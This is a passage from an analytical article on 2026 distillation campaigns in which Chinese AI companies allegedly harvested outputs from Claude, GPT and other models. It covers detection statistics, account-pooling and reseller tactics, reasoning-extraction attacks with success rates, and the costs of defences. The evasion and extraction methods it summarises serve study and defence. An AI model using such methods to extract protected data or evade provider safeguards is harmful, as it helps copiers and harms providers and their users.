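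Counting each account's requests doesn't help much, because copiers spread their requests across many accounts. In July 2026, OpenAI found 16,000 suspicious prompts over two days from 4,000 users, an average of four each (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or between five and six per account per day. Any limit low enough to stop this would stop ordinary customers first.

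But running all those accounts leaves traces. Anthropic linked one set of accounts to DeepSeek after noticing identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It then traced the accounts to particular researchers using request metadata, the technical information that accompanies each request. Metadata from another set matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. A third campaign fitted MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

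US agencies recommend watching for other signs, such as new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage and subscriptions that carry as much traffic as a large company would generate. The advice comes from a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026) by the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI.

### Rare copiers and false alarms

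When copiers are rare, even a good detector can flag too many innocent accounts for its results to justify automatic bans. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to copiers. A detector that catches 95 per cent of copiers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of other accounts will flag 950 copiers and 999 innocent accounts. If the provider automatically banned every flagged account, more than half of the banned accounts would be innocent.

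Looking at linked accounts together makes copying much easier to detect. Suppose the provider can sort its accounts into 10,000 groups of 100 that share a payment method or a network, and the copiers fill ten of these groups. If false alarms occur at random, an innocent group has about a 0.015 per cent chance of containing three or more flagged accounts. Only one or two innocent groups would contain that many, while each of the copiers' groups would contain about 95. A threshold of ten flagged accounts would separate the copiers' groups from the innocent ones almost perfectly.

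In practice, false alarms cluster. A company that gives all its staff the same prompt template could set off the detector on dozens of linked accounts at once. A group of linked accounts can also contain requests from several sources. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests. It later found DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's requests in accounts it had tied to Alibaba. This mixing makes it harder to tell how many requests came from each company.

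### The disclosures of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges (prompts and their responses) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by agents, tool use |
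| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use, programming, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of responses, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |

Other American companies made similar accusations that month. Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, as Just Security reports.

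Anthropic's September report covers seven companies and much larger numbers.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collected Claude's written-out reasoning to train its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the exchanges |
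| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Forwarded selected customers' requests and extracted reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Extracted and cleaned reasoning traces, graded other models' answers |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude |

The forwarded requests were a form of model substitution, since customers who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi got answers from Claude, but in this case Moonshot gained training data. Kimi K3 sometimes called itself Claude on 17 July, and if Moonshot was forwarding requests that week, some of those answers could have come from Claude itself.

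The other two companies' methods show the limits of traffic analysis. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. These people were real users asking ordinary questions, so their requests would not have looked like distillation. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller of American models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax did this to collect customers' exchanges, partly because the reseller offers no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own.

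In their advisory, also from September, the agencies write that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (named as Z.AI) extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. At the end of the month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described the July case. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI shut the operation down. The company wasn't sure that all the activity was related, but attributed a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot.

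There are few public replies to these accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April memo in which the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based actors of copying American models. The Chinese embassy called that claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Johnson asked Moonshot about OpenAI's accusation, but his article includes no answer. Anthropic's two disclosures don't include a response from any of the companies it accuses.

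### From collecting outputs to training on them

Traffic can be strong evidence that somebody collected a model's outputs, but it is weaker evidence of who did it, at least for outsiders, who have to trust the provider's account. Anthropic names the kinds of evidence it relied on, such as network addresses and metadata, but doesn't publish the records. OpenAI gave no technical evidence for its attribution to Moonshot and told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons. Withholding the details may be justified, since publishing the signals would help copiers avoid them.

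A company that collects outputs from a rival's model may not be training on them. It might be using the model to test its own products, compare benchmark scores or clean up existing data. Occasionally the traffic includes direct evidence of training. SenseTime, for instance, used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs, so a record of the training may have passed through Anthropic's servers. Anthropic also states that Alibaba's transcripts helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it doesn't explain how it knows. A provenance test on the models or a watermark in the transcripts could provide separate evidence.

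Even proof that a company trained on the teacher's outputs would not show how much they helped. Measuring that directly would require training the same model with and without those outputs, which only the accused company can do. Providers can run a similar experiment on their own student models. Anthropic reports that in its research, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns harvested. This makes a benefit plausible, but Anthropic gives no figures, and the gain would depend on how good the student already was.

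The advisory makes the strongest claims about training, but its lists of copied models are puzzling. The agencies write that DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The 12 include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period they give. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These mistakes make it hard to rely on the advisory for which model learned from which, though the underlying intelligence may still be right.

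### Defences

OpenAI bans thousands of coordinated accounts a week, and sometimes tens of thousands, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of the start of a campaign. But bans don't always end a campaign. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

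Both companies have therefore also made the teacher's raw reasoning harder to extract. OpenAI tested how much this matters by training students from the same base model on either exact reasoning traces or the summaries and answers that customers normally see. The students trained on exact traces did better on cybersecurity tests. However, researchers reported in September 2026 that defences can look stronger right after distillation than they do after the copier trains the student further.

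In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. This is Anthropic's own estimate, and it seems to cover only reasoning tokens, judging by the company's wording in Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Copiers may therefore still be collecting ordinary answers in bulk.

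An estimate like this also omits any copying the provider doesn't notice. Suppose copiers used to extract 100 units of reasoning, all visible to the provider, and now extract 5 visible units and 20 hidden ones. The provider would report a 95 per cent reduction, but the true reduction would be 75 per cent. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past the full set of defences, and that it doesn't know how long the results will last.

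OpenAI's evidence comes from a controlled test in which AI models tried to extract protected reasoning. The attacks succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. A low average can mislead, because an attacker can search for the exceptions. Anthropic describes a laboratory that tried over 12,000 approaches on Claude and then used the few that worked on a larger scale. At a success rate of 0.2 per cent, a search of that size would find about 24 working approaches.

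### What the defences cost ordinary users

Some of the burden falls on developers who have never copied anything. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains a rule that stops customers from editing the earlier part of a conversation that contains Claude's reasoning. The rule covers new API accounts on several current models and every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Developers often make such edits for ordinary reasons, such as shortening a long conversation or changing an agent's tools. They must now adapt their software or let the system discard the reasoning, which can significantly increase the number of tokens the model writes.

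Anthropic can also charge customers for requests it wrongly blocks. Since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests in categories where it measures a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. Even a rate this low can affect software agents, because they make many requests. If the rate were exactly 0.1 per cent and errors were independent, an honest agent making 1,000 requests would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrongful block.

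Hiding the reasoning also reduces safety. O'Shei argues that the first sign that an agent has gone wrong is often in its reasoning, so customers who can't read it may not stop the agent before it does damage. Summaries preserve some of this warning, but customers can't check what they leave out.

The agencies recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" for suspected copiers, to make the responses less useful for training. A customer flagged by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing why, and could hardly complain. Anthropic apologised in June 2026 for putting safeguards in Claude Fable 5 that users couldn't see. It said that invisible safeguards were quicker to ship and caused very few false positives, but that this was "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

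### How much copying explains

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the accused companies' strategy. The scale shows that the companies wanted the data badly, but not how much of their models' abilities came from it. The agencies also object that the $5.6 million DeepSeek quoted for training is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data. That would be a fair criticism of the figure regardless of how much the data contributed to the model.

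Sokhansanj asked in July 2026 how much copying contributes. Nathan Lambert, who has helped build the open Olmo models, had already made an independent estimate for the February campaigns in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would mean that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. The Olmo 3 project used about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, and Lambert thinks ten times as much would be reasonable, so this much data could meaningfully improve a model.

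He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, though their purpose matters more than their number. They probably are negligible for a large model with its own well-developed training data. This is less clear for a smaller student, since Bespoke-32B made large gains in competition mathematics from just 17,000 of R1's solutions.

Lambert still doubts that copying is crucial to what the Chinese companies achieve after pretraining. A teacher's text sometimes makes a student worse, so using it well takes research of its own. The best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the student has to generate most of the text itself, and the companies' published work shows that they are very good at this. His argument about reinforcement learning is the stronger of the two, but a teacher can still help at that stage by grading the student's text, and Anthropic accuses DeepSeek,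 Zhipu and Xiaomi of using Claude as a judge.

The estimate is also out of date. The campaigns in Anthropic's September report add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly 12 times the February total. Not all of them produced training data, because Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean text it had already collected, and Moonshot and DeepSeek were partly serving customers. Even so, the increase weakens the case that the numbers are too small to matter much.

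Those making these arguments have a stake in them. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and presents its findings as a reason to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. OpenAI has also called for tighter export controls, according to 新智元. Lambert builds open models with text from other companies' models, so he has an interest in keeping that practice acceptable.

The new defences might eventually provide better evidence of how much copying matters than any of the estimates. If these companies' progress depends mainly on copying, and the defences have cut the data they collect this way by 90 per cent or more, then the models they train from late 2026 onwards should fall further behind American ones. If the gap stays about the same, copying probably mattered less than the agencies believe. Any effect will take time to appear because the companies can keep training on data they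 already have, and chip supplies will also affect the gap.
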